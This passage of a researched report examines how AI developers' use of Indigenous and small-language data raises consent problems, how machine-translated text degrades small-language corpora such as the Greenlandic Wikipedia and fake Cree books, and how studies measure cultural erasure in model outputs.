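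The complaint about terms of use is probably the less important one. Those terms are between the provider and whoever downloads its files, so the provider could resolve the complaint by granting Meta permission afterwards, which would change nothing for the speakers. And the speakers, like the elder on the radio, could consent only for themselves.

A New Testament reading contains no secrets, and the people who recorded it presumably wanted others to hear it, so any harm from training on it depends on what the model produces. A speech recogniser produces text, so its users never hear the people whose recordings trained it, but a text-to-speech system produces a voice that can read anything a stranger types. Pine and the two organisations report that communities fear offensive or culturally inappropriate material in their languages, and imitations of members' voices without consent, especially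 of members who have died. A person who agreed to read the Gospel of Mark aloud has not consented to these uses.

### Ten questions for technology companies

The same document ends with ten questions for communities to put to companies. Many concern facts that only the company has, such as the sources of its training data, whether it got consent from the communities as well as from the copyright holders, who decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and what happens when a community objects to a model after its release. Others cover whether the company's policies fit the OCAP and CARE principles, how it tests quality with qualified speakers, how it shares the benefits, and how much more it has invested since the International Decade of Indigenous Languages began in 2022. One question is really an accusation, because it repeats the charge against Meta before asking about the company's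 policies.

Perhaps the sharpest question is how a company verifies that the speakers it works with have the "mandate and authority" to share what belongs to their community. It is meant for developers who treat one person's consent as the consent of a whole people. But to answer it, a foreign company would have to judge who speaks for that people, which some communities may dislike nearly as much.

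Companies don't have to answer, but a community can treat silence as a reason to refuse a partnership. The document advises communities not to rush into partnerships and to vet requests for data. It also recommends protecting online recordings from scraping or removing some of them from public view.

### How an open licence multiplies the problem

Whisper is still the default open speech recogniser four years after its release. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists Whisper's permissive licence among the reasons, because it lets a company put the model into a commercial product "without a conversation". This is convenient for engineers, but Te Hiku wanted a conversation, and the lack of one is close to its whole complaint.

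An open licence gives permission in advance to everyone, including people who will build and license further models. Distil-Whisper was trained on transcripts that Whisper had produced, so a later model can benefit from Whisper's training data even if its developers never handle the original recordings. Someone else has fine-tuned a small version of Whisper for te reo and published it as *Whisper Small Maori* on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Its page lists a word error rate of about 30 per cent, but the section on intended uses and limitations contains only "More information needed".

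A programmer who downloads a model trained on Indigenous speech or knowledge taken without permission sees a valid licence and has no reason to suspect that anyone earlier in the supply chain lacked permission. One act of taking therefore leads to many uses, mostly by programmers acting in good faith, and an Indigenous people that wanted to object would have to find them all.

### What can be withdrawn from a trained model

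A request on Hugging Face shows how little control people can regain over data already used to train a model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how others may use their data, then retraining and re-releasing every version of Whisper without te reo Māori. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could do the retraining, because it had released 11 models but not the training data.

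Gandhi suggested blocking Māori output instead. Before transcribing a recording, Whisper assigns each language it supports a log probability, the logarithm of the estimated chance that the speech is in that language. If a programmer sets the value for Māori to minus infinity, the chance becomes zero and Whisper never labels speech as Māori. The block is easy to add, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone with their own copy can leave it out. It also seems to hurt the wrong people, since a Māori speaker who used the blocked version would presumably get a transcript in whichever language scored next highest.

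Mahelona, who joined the discussion, said "we want to know what data was used, where it came from", and did not ask for the recordings themselves. OpenAI could meet this request without retraining anything.

Other remedies are partial too. A tribe can take its recordings off its website, which prevents new copies but doesn't remove those that crawlers have already made. It can also ask whoever hosts a dataset to delete it. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from its work. Deletion may keep a language's data out of future models, but it doesn't change models already trained on that data. Even if OpenAI retrained Whisper without te reo, the old versions would still work on every computer that already had them.

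A company that keeps a model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, so Māori might have had more success with OpenAI if Whisper had been closed. But then Te Hiku couldn't have fine-tuned it, and small communities that wanted to adapt it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. An open release is practically irreversible, so companies should ask for consent first. Pine and the two organisations want companies to obtain clear consent from a "community language authority" before releasing models or data as open source.

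### Showing that a people's knowledge is in a corpus

Te Hiku knew about the 1,381 hours because OpenAI published the figure. Most communities have less information. They could ask a chatbot about a restricted story, and if it recites the story almost word for word, its training data very likely contained some version, though perhaps an anthropologist's. If it doesn't, this proves little, because a model cannot reproduce most of its training data. Communities cannot test a speech recogniser this way, because it only transcribes the audio it is given.

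Searching the texts themselves is more reliable, when they are available. In October 2026, Azin and colleagues at Carleton University published IKTRACE, a system for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic literature. They applied it to 417 articles and reports on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, from a wildlife genomics project and a government programme on contaminants in traditional food.

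Inuit partners and the researchers first developed a list of terms to look for, covering nine domains such as food systems, governance and traditional medicine. They did this at a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in January 2024, and in calls over the next two years. The partners also wanted proper credit, for instance for an elder who had coined a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect. Training a language model usually preserves such a word but not its link to the person who coined it.

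IKTRACE then searches the documents in three ways:

- One program picks out names of communities, knowledge holders, organisations and places. It found more than 100,000.
- Another converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the terms in each of 11 categories. It averages the terms in a category and keeps any sentence whose similarity to that average exceeds 0.5. This gave over 6,500 matches.
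- A commercial service based on language models extracts passages under ten headings, such as Inuit law and traditional territory. It produced over 64,000 items.

One expert reviewed a fifth of the names and accepted about 95 per cent of those. Two professors and a doctoral student, all of whom work closely with Indigenous communities, each checked 35 of the matched sentences, 105 in total. They judged 82 (78 per cent) useful to communities and 68 (65 per cent) correctly categorised.

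Azin and colleagues describe the overall results as highly accurate, which fits the names much better than the sentences. A category that is wrong about a third of the time is good enough for sorting documents before a person reads them, but a council could not rely on it in a dispute. The sample is small, and only one expert judged each sentence, so nobody knows how often the experts would have disagreed. The check also did not measure how much IKTRACE missed, which is the number a community most needs if it wants to prove its knowledge is absent from a collection. In some passages from the commercial service, the researchers found invented or misattributed relationships.

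A community is better placed than a professor, even one with close ties to it, to judge what is "useful to the community." IKTRACE's categories have Inuit authority, but its findings will not until community members review the results directly, which Azin and colleagues plan for the next phase.

To dispute a developer's use of its knowledge, a community would need to know which published texts contain that knowledge and which texts the developer used. IKTRACE helps only with the first. It searches research papers, not the training data of any commercial model, so a match in an Arctic journal becomes evidence against a company only if the company discloses that it trained on that journal. IKTRACE also deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. This is sensible, because a searchable list of a people's secrets would be dangerous, but it means the system can't detect the most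 serious leaks. Those leaks would be easier to detect if the developer let the community search the training corpus in private.

### The developers' case for wide collection

Developers can reply that a company required to negotiate with a thousand communities first would probably drop most of them, starting with those that have no council or archive. They can add that much of what a speech model learns from large languages carries over to small ones. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026), on an Indigenous language of the Upper Rio Negro region, makes this case. Because Whisper has already trained on many languages, people can adapt it to a new one with comparatively little transcribed speech, which helps where recordings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Smart, Hutchinson and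 colleagues, many of whom work at Google, see possible benefits for translation, language preservation and economic development, but insist that collection must not be extractive.

Speech recognition tools work for many languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested the large version of Whisper on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. It got 7.5 per cent of characters wrong in the typical language, and the error rate was below 15 per cent in 35 of the 58.

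A speech model can nominally support a language and still fail to transcribe it. *WAXAL* (2026) reports on Malagasy, which millions of people speak in Madagascar. Without further training, Whisper produced gibberish or wrong content for 77 per cent of 2,290 samples and used the wrong script for another 16 per cent. After fine-tuning, it repeated short fragments in 87 per cent of the samples, and its word error rate was 1.10, which means that it made more errors than there were words. Only 14 samples were properly corrected. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2026), the linguist Steven Bird doubts that collecting more data will help. He argues that 90 per cent of languages outside the most populous have no standardised writing, that there will never be enough data for robust models of them, and that most of their speakers already use a larger language to get information. "Never" may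 be too strong given how fast these models improve, but the lack of standardised writing is a serious problem for any system that learns by matching sound to text.

Jones told Scoop that accepting a tool with 50 per cent accuracy for te reo was "just unacceptable", and that harming a language is sometimes worse than doing nothing. Whether a people harms its own language by withholding its data depends a good deal on the terms it offers for access.

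The argument from shared learning also justifies training on a great deal of speech, most of which will come from large languages, but it gives developers little reason to include te reo without asking. OpenAI could have left out the 0.2 per cent, and Te Hiku could then have fine-tuned Whisper with its own recordings, much as it did in its experiment. The resulting model might have been somewhat worse, and performance in related languages such as Hawaiian might have dropped a little too. The loss for those languages is awkward because their speakers would have had no say in the Māori decision.

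For some purposes a community needs little data. Researchers at the University of Waikato built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, with a word error rate of 6.78 per cent, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). The speaker is a language expert from the Waikato-Maniapoto region, and the developers intend the model as a template that other iwi can adapt to their own dialects, as Te Ao Māori News reported in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). This weakens the claim that communities must choose between mass scraping and no technology. It doesn't show that they can do without large models, because synthesising one person's voice is a much smaller task than recognising everybody's speech.

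Asking for permission is still considerable work for a project with more than 1,000 languages, though the amount varies by language. In British Columbia, a developer could start with the First Peoples' Cultural Council, which has existed since 1990. Where no such body exists, a developer might reasonably go ahead, provided it publishes its sources and keeps the model on its own servers until speakers have had a chance to object.

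## Machine-made text in Greenlandic and other small languages

Much of the purported small-language text on the open web comes from people who don't speak the language and used software whose output they couldn't check. The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the best-known example. Radio archives, by contrast, contain the speech of people who know the language, even when developers scrape them without permission.

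### How the Greenlandic Wikipedia closed

Greenlandic, an Inuit language with roughly 60,000 speakers, is the official language of Greenland. Jacob Judah reported on the Greenlandic Wikipedia in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, had become its administrator about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of the articles, and more and more of them seemed to have pasted in machine translations. Wehr found basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and an article that listed Canada's population as 41.

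On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, which decides which Wikipedia editions may exist, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. A committee member gave the reasons in a comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translators, and later tools like Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". The member added that Greenlanders seemed to dislike the project. The committee wanted any remaining content moved to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions until the committee approves them.

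The encyclopaedia also had too few fluent editors. Twenty could have corrected or deleted the bad text. Eurac Research's *Greenland* connects the case to the wider position of Greenlandic. Danish is still the language of advancement, and public authorities often write legal documents in it. Greenlanders who read Danish already have a much larger encyclopaedia in that language, which may be why so few wrote for the Greenlandic one.

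The closure of a Wikipedia edition need not be permanent. The edition in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator and was dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it through community organising and technical training. It became an official edition in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026).

### How much of the text is machine-made

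Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told Judah that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know the languages, but their figures are estimates rather than counts.

Existing counts mostly measure where text came from. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 Wikipedia articles in many languages and flagged those created by bots or by Wikipedia's own translation tool, as well as those edited mostly by bots. It flagged 13.3 per cent of articles overall and 7 per cent or less in most European editions, but 41.5 per cent in Swahili (44 of 106 articles). The Swahili figure falls within the volunteers' range but doesn't confirm it, because a person may have corrected a flagged article before publishing it, and the audit would miss text pasted in from Google Translate.

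In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition of Wikipedia through filters that developers normally use to clean messy web pages. The filters removed characters from the wrong alphabet and duplicate or near-duplicate articles. This cut about 29 per cent of articles but only 12 per cent of characters. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80 per cent of its 6.1 million articles, and an earlier estimate attributed 99 per cent of that edition to bots. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60 per cent of its articles to exact duplicates alone, many of which contained only the word for "reference". The filters don't catch mistranslations in the right alphabet, and Tatariya and colleagues doubt that such text can easily be found without human evaluation.

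In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched the web for sentences that exist in many languages, on the theory that software produced most of them. They collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Translations that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality score, while those in eight or more averaged 68.3. In the ten languages with the least data, the average translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. The researchers conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages they studied.

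The study provides good but indirect evidence. It scored translation quality only for pairs of large languages, such as English and German, and its method doesn't cover languages that no translation software supported. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, so the problem is older than ChatGPT. Many of the most widely translated sentences came from articles on topics such as being taken more seriously at work, or six tips for new boat owners, which somebody had probably written in English to earn advertising money. Even perfect translations of such articles would add little to a small language's record of its own speakers' lives.

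### The feedback loop

The loop starts when someone who doesn't speak a language pastes an article into a translator and publishes the result on Wikipedia, where a crawler copies it. Developers consider Wikipedia one of their better sources and typically repeat its text several times in the training data, so a bad article there may affect a model more than one elsewhere. The model learns the article's false words along with the real ones. When the next person asks it for an article, it produces some of those false words, the person publishes them, and a crawler collects them again.

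Tools that prepare training data can make the problem worse. Developers use programs to sort web pages by language, and Tatariya and colleagues note that one influential program was trained on Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia is largely nonsense, a program trained on it may classify similar nonsense as genuine text in that language. Thompson and colleagues found that another tool, which finds matching sentences in two languages, scored machine translations about 2.8 per cent higher on average than human ones. Developers who keep the highest-scoring pairs will therefore tend to keep machine translations.

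An invented example shows why scarcity matters so much. Suppose one language has a million good pages online and another has a thousand, and software adds a thousand bad pages to each. Bad pages then make up 0.1 per cent of the first language's text and half of the second's. If a word appears once in every hundred pages and the software always gets it wrong, the larger language's text contains the right form 10,000 times and the wrong form 10 times. The smaller language's text contains each form 10 times, so a model trained on it has no basis for favouring the right one.

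Suppose this second model then writes 2,000 more pages, in which the word appears 20 times. If it only copies the proportions it saw, it gets 10 wrong and the share of wrong forms stays at half. If it also makes new mistakes and gets 15 wrong, the share rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. The share therefore rises when models add errors of their own faster than speakers add good text, and not necessarily in every round.

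There is evidence for the separate steps of the loop, but none of these studies traces a false word through all of them. *SMOL* (2025), which presents professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, mentions the loop only as a risk, noting that better translation tools may put more AI-generated text online and spoil later collections.

Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the text they had filtered out was useful for training. They trained small models in 50 languages on the full and the filtered Wikipedias and had them sort texts by topic. Filtering made little difference for most languages, but it improved the Cebuano model by 12 per cent. It made the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only about 13,000 articles, worse by about as much, after removing more than half of those articles. When the researchers adapted a model already trained on other languages,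 filtering helped Acehnese. Deleting text can evidently make a model worse when there is little text to begin with. But the filters mostly removed repetitive rather than false text, and a model that can sort articles by topic may still be unable to write a correct sentence.

### Language books by untraceable experts

Sellers on Amazon have offered text of this kind to learners as reference books, at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, the books have nearly identical covers and claim to teach languages including Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot. The biography of Thomas Bear, the supposed author of the Plains Cree volumes, lists many workshops and seminars, but reporters found no trace of him.

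In *AI* (2024), a technical report marked as work in progress, the linguist Antti Arppe of the University of Alberta checked the entries for what the books presented as the most common Plains Cree words. Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong. The books translate *amisk* ("beaver") as "time" and *êkwa* ("and") as "thing". They translate the verb for having a meal as "get", with an example sentence that supposedly means "I get two medicines". Many of the sentences contain real Cree words but don't follow Cree grammar, which puts the subject of a verb into the verb itself.

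Arppe had feared that someone had scraped the university's Cree dictionary, but found no sign of direct scraping. When asked for common Cree words, ChatGPT produced similar lists. It translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in one answer, which is about right, and as "good" in another. This shows that a chatbot could have written the books, but does not prove that one did. APTN also ran the introduction to Bear's book on adjectives through three AI detectors. All three rated it 100 per cent AI-generated, but such detectors are unreliable.

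The source of the errors hardly matters to a learner. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, saw within seconds that something was wrong with the adjectives book. Some words were unrecognisable, and Lewis pointed out that Cree doesn't fully have adjectives.

Amazon removed that book and several others after APTN contacted the company. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the verb book in the Ojibwe series, found it "riddled with inaccurate translations" and reported it to Amazon, according to Becking in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. The series became unavailable after an outcry on social media but later returned under new listings. In March 2026, CBC News reported in *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* that AI-generated dictionaries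 and elders' teachings were still circulating online.

Amazon's rules allow AI-generated books if the author discloses it, and its spokesperson told APTN that the company removes books that break its guidelines. In practice, somebody who knows the language has to notice the problem first. Arppe found similar titles for Norn, once the language of Orkney and Shetland, which has no native speakers left to report them. Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) recounts how the journalist Kara Swisher had some fake books about herself taken down after writing to Amazon's chief executive that they were costing her money. Swisher could complain about her own losses, but no one can claim damages for a language, though a Cree learner can perhaps ask for a refund.

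### What has been measured

The most direct measure of damage to a written record would be its share of false forms, meaning words that no speaker recognises or uses in that way. Arppe did something like this for 15 dictionary entries. The larger studies count bots, duplicates and translated sentences, which are easier to find automatically but are only rough substitutes. Software that detects AI-generated text won't soon fill the gap. *TSM-Bench* (2026), which tests such software on Wikipedia articles, treats Vietnamese as a "low-resource" language even though the Vietnamese edition has 3,686 active users. Measuring false forms in Greenlandic would take a random sample of web pages and several fluent readers, who would have to agree on which forms are errors and which are dialect.

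Harm to learners has so far been asserted rather than shown. McLeod-Shabogesic worries that beginners will have to unlearn what the books taught them and will become discouraged, and Lewis has similar fears. These fears are plausible, and both people have classroom experience, but neither reports a student who learned a false word from one of these books. A teacher could look for such cases by testing new students on the books' typical errors and asking what they had studied from.

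No one has measured the loss of trust either, though it may be the more serious harm. Lewis says that Plains Cree instructors generally know one another, so they can spot a fake expert. A beginner in a distant city can't, and may come to doubt real books by unfamiliar authors as well. A survey of learners could show whether this is happening.

### Few readers, human amateurs and the Inari Sámi answer

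Almost nobody read the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and its lack of users was one of the reasons for closing it. False words on unread pages don't mislead anyone, so this is a fair objection to the claim that the pages were corrupting Greenlanders' speech. It is weaker against the worry about training data, because crawlers also copy pages that nobody reads.

Even without AI, outsiders publish poor text in small languages when too few speakers are there to stop them. In 2020 a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of the Scots Wikipedia, mostly by respelling English. Tatariya and colleagues cite research from the same year which found that the Yorùbá and Twi editions appeared to be the work of non-native speakers and lacked necessary accent marks. But the teenager needed years, whereas a chatbot can produce a page in seconds, and its sentences may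 look more convincing to anyone who doesn't know the language.

Speakers of Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland with only a few hundred speakers, have responded by publishing more good text. Judah reported that fluent speakers check the articles in their Wikipedia and that schools use it. In the invented example above, adding another thousand good pages would cut the share of bad pages from a half to a third without anyone having to find and delete them. Greenlandic has over a hundred times as many speakers as Inari Sámi, so the number of speakers cannot decide whether an edition succeeds. Tatariya and colleagues placed the editions of 113 of the least-resourced languages in their top tier, which suggests that other small communities also maintain theirs, although the filters used would have missed fluent nonsense.

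A machine can produce good text if speakers are in charge of it. Polar Journal's *greenlandic ai translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes how Greenland's largest newspaper, *Sermitsiaq*, accepted a Danish company's offer to build a tool that translates its articles from Danish into Greenlandic. Its editor-in-chief, Masaana Egede, had doubted that a computer could ever learn the language. A newspaper has staff who can correct the output, and it risks its reputation if they don't.

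The Inari Sámi approach requires speakers with time to write, and good pages on the open web are as easy to scrape as bad ones. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers in the Inuit regions of Canada are building tools for Inuktitut but want them to remain community-owned to guard against malicious uses. A community that publishes freely improves the next model's grammar but gives up some of its say over how people use that model.

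## Tests for cultural erasure in model outputs

Cultural erasure is harder to detect than the nonsense on the worst Greenlandic Wikipedia pages, which any fluent reader could recognize. Every sentence a model writes about a people may be true, but the model can still do harm through what it leaves out or plays down. To measure that harm, researchers must first decide what the model should have written. Since 2023, they have tried to measure it for cities, countries, varieties of English, and peoples whose homelands cross a border.

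### What PaLM wrote about 50 cities

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of "erasure" from media studies, where scholars use the term when newspapers and television ignore or caricature communities. The researchers, who all work at Google, looked for omission and simplification in the company's own models. Omission means that a model doesn't mention a culture at all, while simplification means that it gives a one-dimensional view of a rich culture.

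The test for simplification used PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters. For each of 50 cities across the continents, PaLM answered five prompts ten times each, producing 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, 11 professional data labellers in India marked which of nine themes, such as culture, economy, history and social issues, each description touched on. Three labellers read each description, and a theme counted if at least two marked it.

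Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. On the economy, seven of the ten highest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. About half of the 50 cities are on those two continents, so ten cities picked at random would include about five from them. The culture scores are therefore much more lopsided by region than the economy scores.

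Africa stood out most. The labellers found the economic theme in 19.96 per cent of descriptions of African cities, a higher share than for any other continent. They found culture in 21.42 per cent, significantly less than for Europe, North America or Latin America. PaLM still mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy when describing African cities, so its emphasis on their economies appears only in comparison with other continents. However, one of the five prompts explicitly asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. A model that mentioned culture only in response to that prompt would do so in 20 per cent of descriptions, which is only slightly below the share for African cities.

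The instructions to the labellers may have widened the gap. They illustrated culture with "art, architecture, museums, language", and their sample text described Paris, with its cafés, wine and fashion. A labeller who had just read it might not count a street market or a naming ceremony as culture. Qadri and colleagues concede that crowd workers may lack the knowledge to judge so many places. The culture score probably partly measures how much a description resembles one of Paris.

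PaLM also had instructions to be "respectful, polite and inclusive", with examples meant to discourage stereotypes, but the pattern appeared anyway. This is unsurprising, because a paragraph about Luanda's oil industry doesn't insult anyone, and the problem becomes visible only when someone reads hundreds of such paragraphs side by side.

### Eight missing sub-regions

To test for omission, Qadri and colleagues asked for travel advice from PaLM 2, a model Google offered in 2023 as a service for developers to build on. The questions had the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The researchers sampled ten answers for each combination of seven interests (architecture, art, cultural experiences, history, museums, a spiritual journey and "authentic places") and four kinds of application, for a total of 280. They then sorted the cities into 22 sub-regions of the world, some of which appear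 below.

| Sub-region | Share of answers that named it | Most common city, as a share of the sub-region's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London (100%) |
| North America | 21.8% | New York (67%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi (68%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech (60%) |
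| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | Sydney (100%) |
| Western Africa | 0% | none |

PaLM 2's outputs never included a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia. They also omitted most places in the regions that seemed overrepresented. London was the only city included from Northern Europe, so a user interested in architecture would not have learned about Copenhagen or Edinburgh from them. Australia and New Zealand did no better than Northern Africa, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't explain the results.

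The cities PaLM 2 named also varied with the person's interest. European cities came up for almost every interest, while Southern Asia appeared mainly for spiritual journeys and Eastern Europe only for architecture. When PaLM 2 named African cities at all, it tended to name them for people who wanted "authentic places".

Some omission is unavoidable. When the researchers asked the question directly, the model could answer with a single city, such as "Paris", which leaves out 21 of the 22 sub-regions. The tutoring application might list five cities. The researchers therefore judged omission over the whole set of answers.

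### What zero in 280 establishes

PaLM 2 could score zero even if it sometimes recommends a West African city. Suppose it does so with probability *p*, independently in each answer. The chance of seeing none in 280 answers is then (1 − *p*)²⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.1 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 1.1 per cent, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

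The independence assumption is doubtful because the 280 answers came from only 28 different prompts. The bound is reasonable for the average over those prompts, since the model generated each answer separately. But ten answers to one prompt are little evidence of how the model would respond to another. If each prompt counts only once, there are 28 observations and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. For a single prompt with ten answers, it is about 26 per cent.

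PaLM 2 very rarely recommended West Africa to these travellers, but it might have done so more often for travellers with other interests. The seven interests tested did not include music, food or textiles, for which a well-read adviser might suggest Bamako or Accra before Zurich.

Google has since replaced both models, but studies have also found omission in newer ones. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested university recommendations from three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B covered the most countries, at 48 per cent, while Gemma covered 17.4 per cent. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models asked for travel advice still over-represent places that are already popular. They also name fewer places in poorer countries and describe them in less detail.

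### Six parts of a claim of erasure

A missing city isn't always an erased one. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose a definition that forces researchers to say why an absence is wrong. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds language software.) A claim of erasure has six parts, which the West African cities illustrate:

- The *target* is whoever or whatever the output erases. Here it is the cities of West Africa, or the cultures they stand for.
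- The *object of analysis* is the place where the erasure happens, in this case the 280 travel answers.
- The *background conditions* are social or historical patterns that it would be wrong to continue. Qadri and colleagues point to Western media, which have long presented Europe as the home of culture and Africa as a place of economic need or potential.
- The *base knowledge* is the information that the output should reflect. A program that summarises a news article needs only the article, but people expect a travel adviser to know the world, including what West Africans have written about their own cities.
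- The *alternative* is a better output that draws on the same base knowledge and does less to continue the background conditions. It might be a list of cities for art lovers that includes Dakar, which hosts a long-running art biennale.
- The *de-emphasis* is how the actual output falls short of the alternative. A city can be missing from a list, or near the bottom of it.

Testing for erasure requires an alternative to compare the outputs with, and this is difficult to specify. It is easy to imagine one list that includes Dakar, but harder to decide how many of the roughly 280 answers in Qadri and colleagues' evidence should mention West Africa. The answers named about 2.4 sub-regions each, so if all 22 sub-regions had equal shares, West Africa would appear in about 30 answers. A share based on population would be slightly higher, because more than 400 million people live there. A share based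 on where tourists already go would presumably be only a handful of answers, in which case a count of zero would hardly need explaining.

Qadri and colleagues don't choose among these numbers. Liu and colleagues had to infer that Qadri's group would prefer the city descriptions to contain equal amounts of information about culture, and the travel advice to omit less. In the nine papers on erasure that Liu's group reviewed, researchers rarely said what they would prefer instead.

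The best alternative may be for an adviser to ask first where the traveller lives, rather than to use shares. The adviser could then send an art lover in Abidjan to Dakar and one in Lyon to Paris.

### Why the choice of baseline is a moral one

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues gave models the words "I live in" and recorded the probability that each of 127 countries came next. They repeated this with 955 versions of the prompt. They compared each country's probability with its share of the 127 countries' English speakers, because the models had been trained on English text. They counted a country as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times its probability.

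The ten models dated from 2019 to 2023 and ranged in size from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They included GPT-Neo and open copies of Meta's LLaMA. GPT-2 rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Twenty-two countries were erased in at least one model, and five of them (Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar) were erased in all ten. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

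Schwöbel and colleagues also measured how severe the erasure was. For each erased country, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its share of speakers and the probability the model gave it, multiplied the result by the share of speakers, and summed these values. The logarithm makes the measure sensitive to small countries that a model gives almost no probability, and the multiplication gives a shortfall more weight where it affects more people.

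Liu and colleagues ask why the probabilities should match the number of English speakers rather than, for example, where a model's users come from. They also point out that it is unclear whether the model erases Pakistan or Pakistanis who speak English, whom it treats as less typical speakers than Canadians.

Whether a country counts as erased can depend on the baseline. Suppose a country has 9 per cent of the world's English speakers, 3 per cent of a model's users and 2 per cent of the country names in its training data, and the model gives it a probability of 2 per cent. The ratio of the country's share of speakers to that probability is 4.5, which counts as erasure, but the ratio for users is only 1.5, which doesn't. For the training data the ratio is 1, because the model reproduces the country's share exactly. The real models were close to this last case, as their probabilities closely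 matched how often each country appeared in the training text.

Choosing a baseline means deciding who is entitled to a mention, and more data cannot settle which choice is right. A baseline of users favours people who can already afford the product. A baseline drawn from the training data favours people who have already published a lot in English. A baseline of English speakers leaves out a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa, though it may seem more neutral.

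The threshold is also a choice. Schwöbel and colleagues picked three because it brought the total for the erased countries closest to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They mention that an American hiring guideline, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as a warning sign, would imply a threshold of 1.25. At that threshold, the invented country counts as erased even when measured against users.

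### Polishing away World Englishes

Models rewrite people's own words as well as describing them to others. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) studies how models change Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English when asked to polish it. For example, "Kindly do the needful" is a polite request in Indian offices. A model may change it to "Please complete the task", which keeps the meaning but loses the deference.

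The researchers collected 1,490 emails, posts and news texts, including 539 in American English for comparison, and listed 108 expressions ("markers") typical of the other three varieties. Five small open models released between 2023 and 2025 (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Apertus-8B-Instruct, DeepHat-7B, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-8B) rewrote every text under three instructions. The first was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the second was to improve its clarity and grammar, and the third was to improve its clarity and grammar while preserving the writer's "cultural voice".

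The headline figure for cultural markers erased is 10.26 per cent, but the models lost 53.1 per cent under the first instruction. The larger figure is a plain count. Five models each rewrote texts containing 624 markers in total, and they lost 1,657 out of a possible 3,120.

The smaller figure is the average loss rate over all 22,350 rewrites. Including the two gentler instructions lowers it only slightly. Most of the gap probably comes from texts that had no markers to lose, since 624 markers can appear in at most 624 of the 1,490 texts. Navneet and colleagues write that they left out texts without markers, but the sample sizes they give for their averages include all 1,490. If a text without markers counts as a loss of zero, it lowers the average. The averages for the three instructions also come to 9.7 per cent, not 10.26, so the decimals mean little. The count is the better guide to how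 a request for professional English affects markers, and it shows that slightly more than half disappear.

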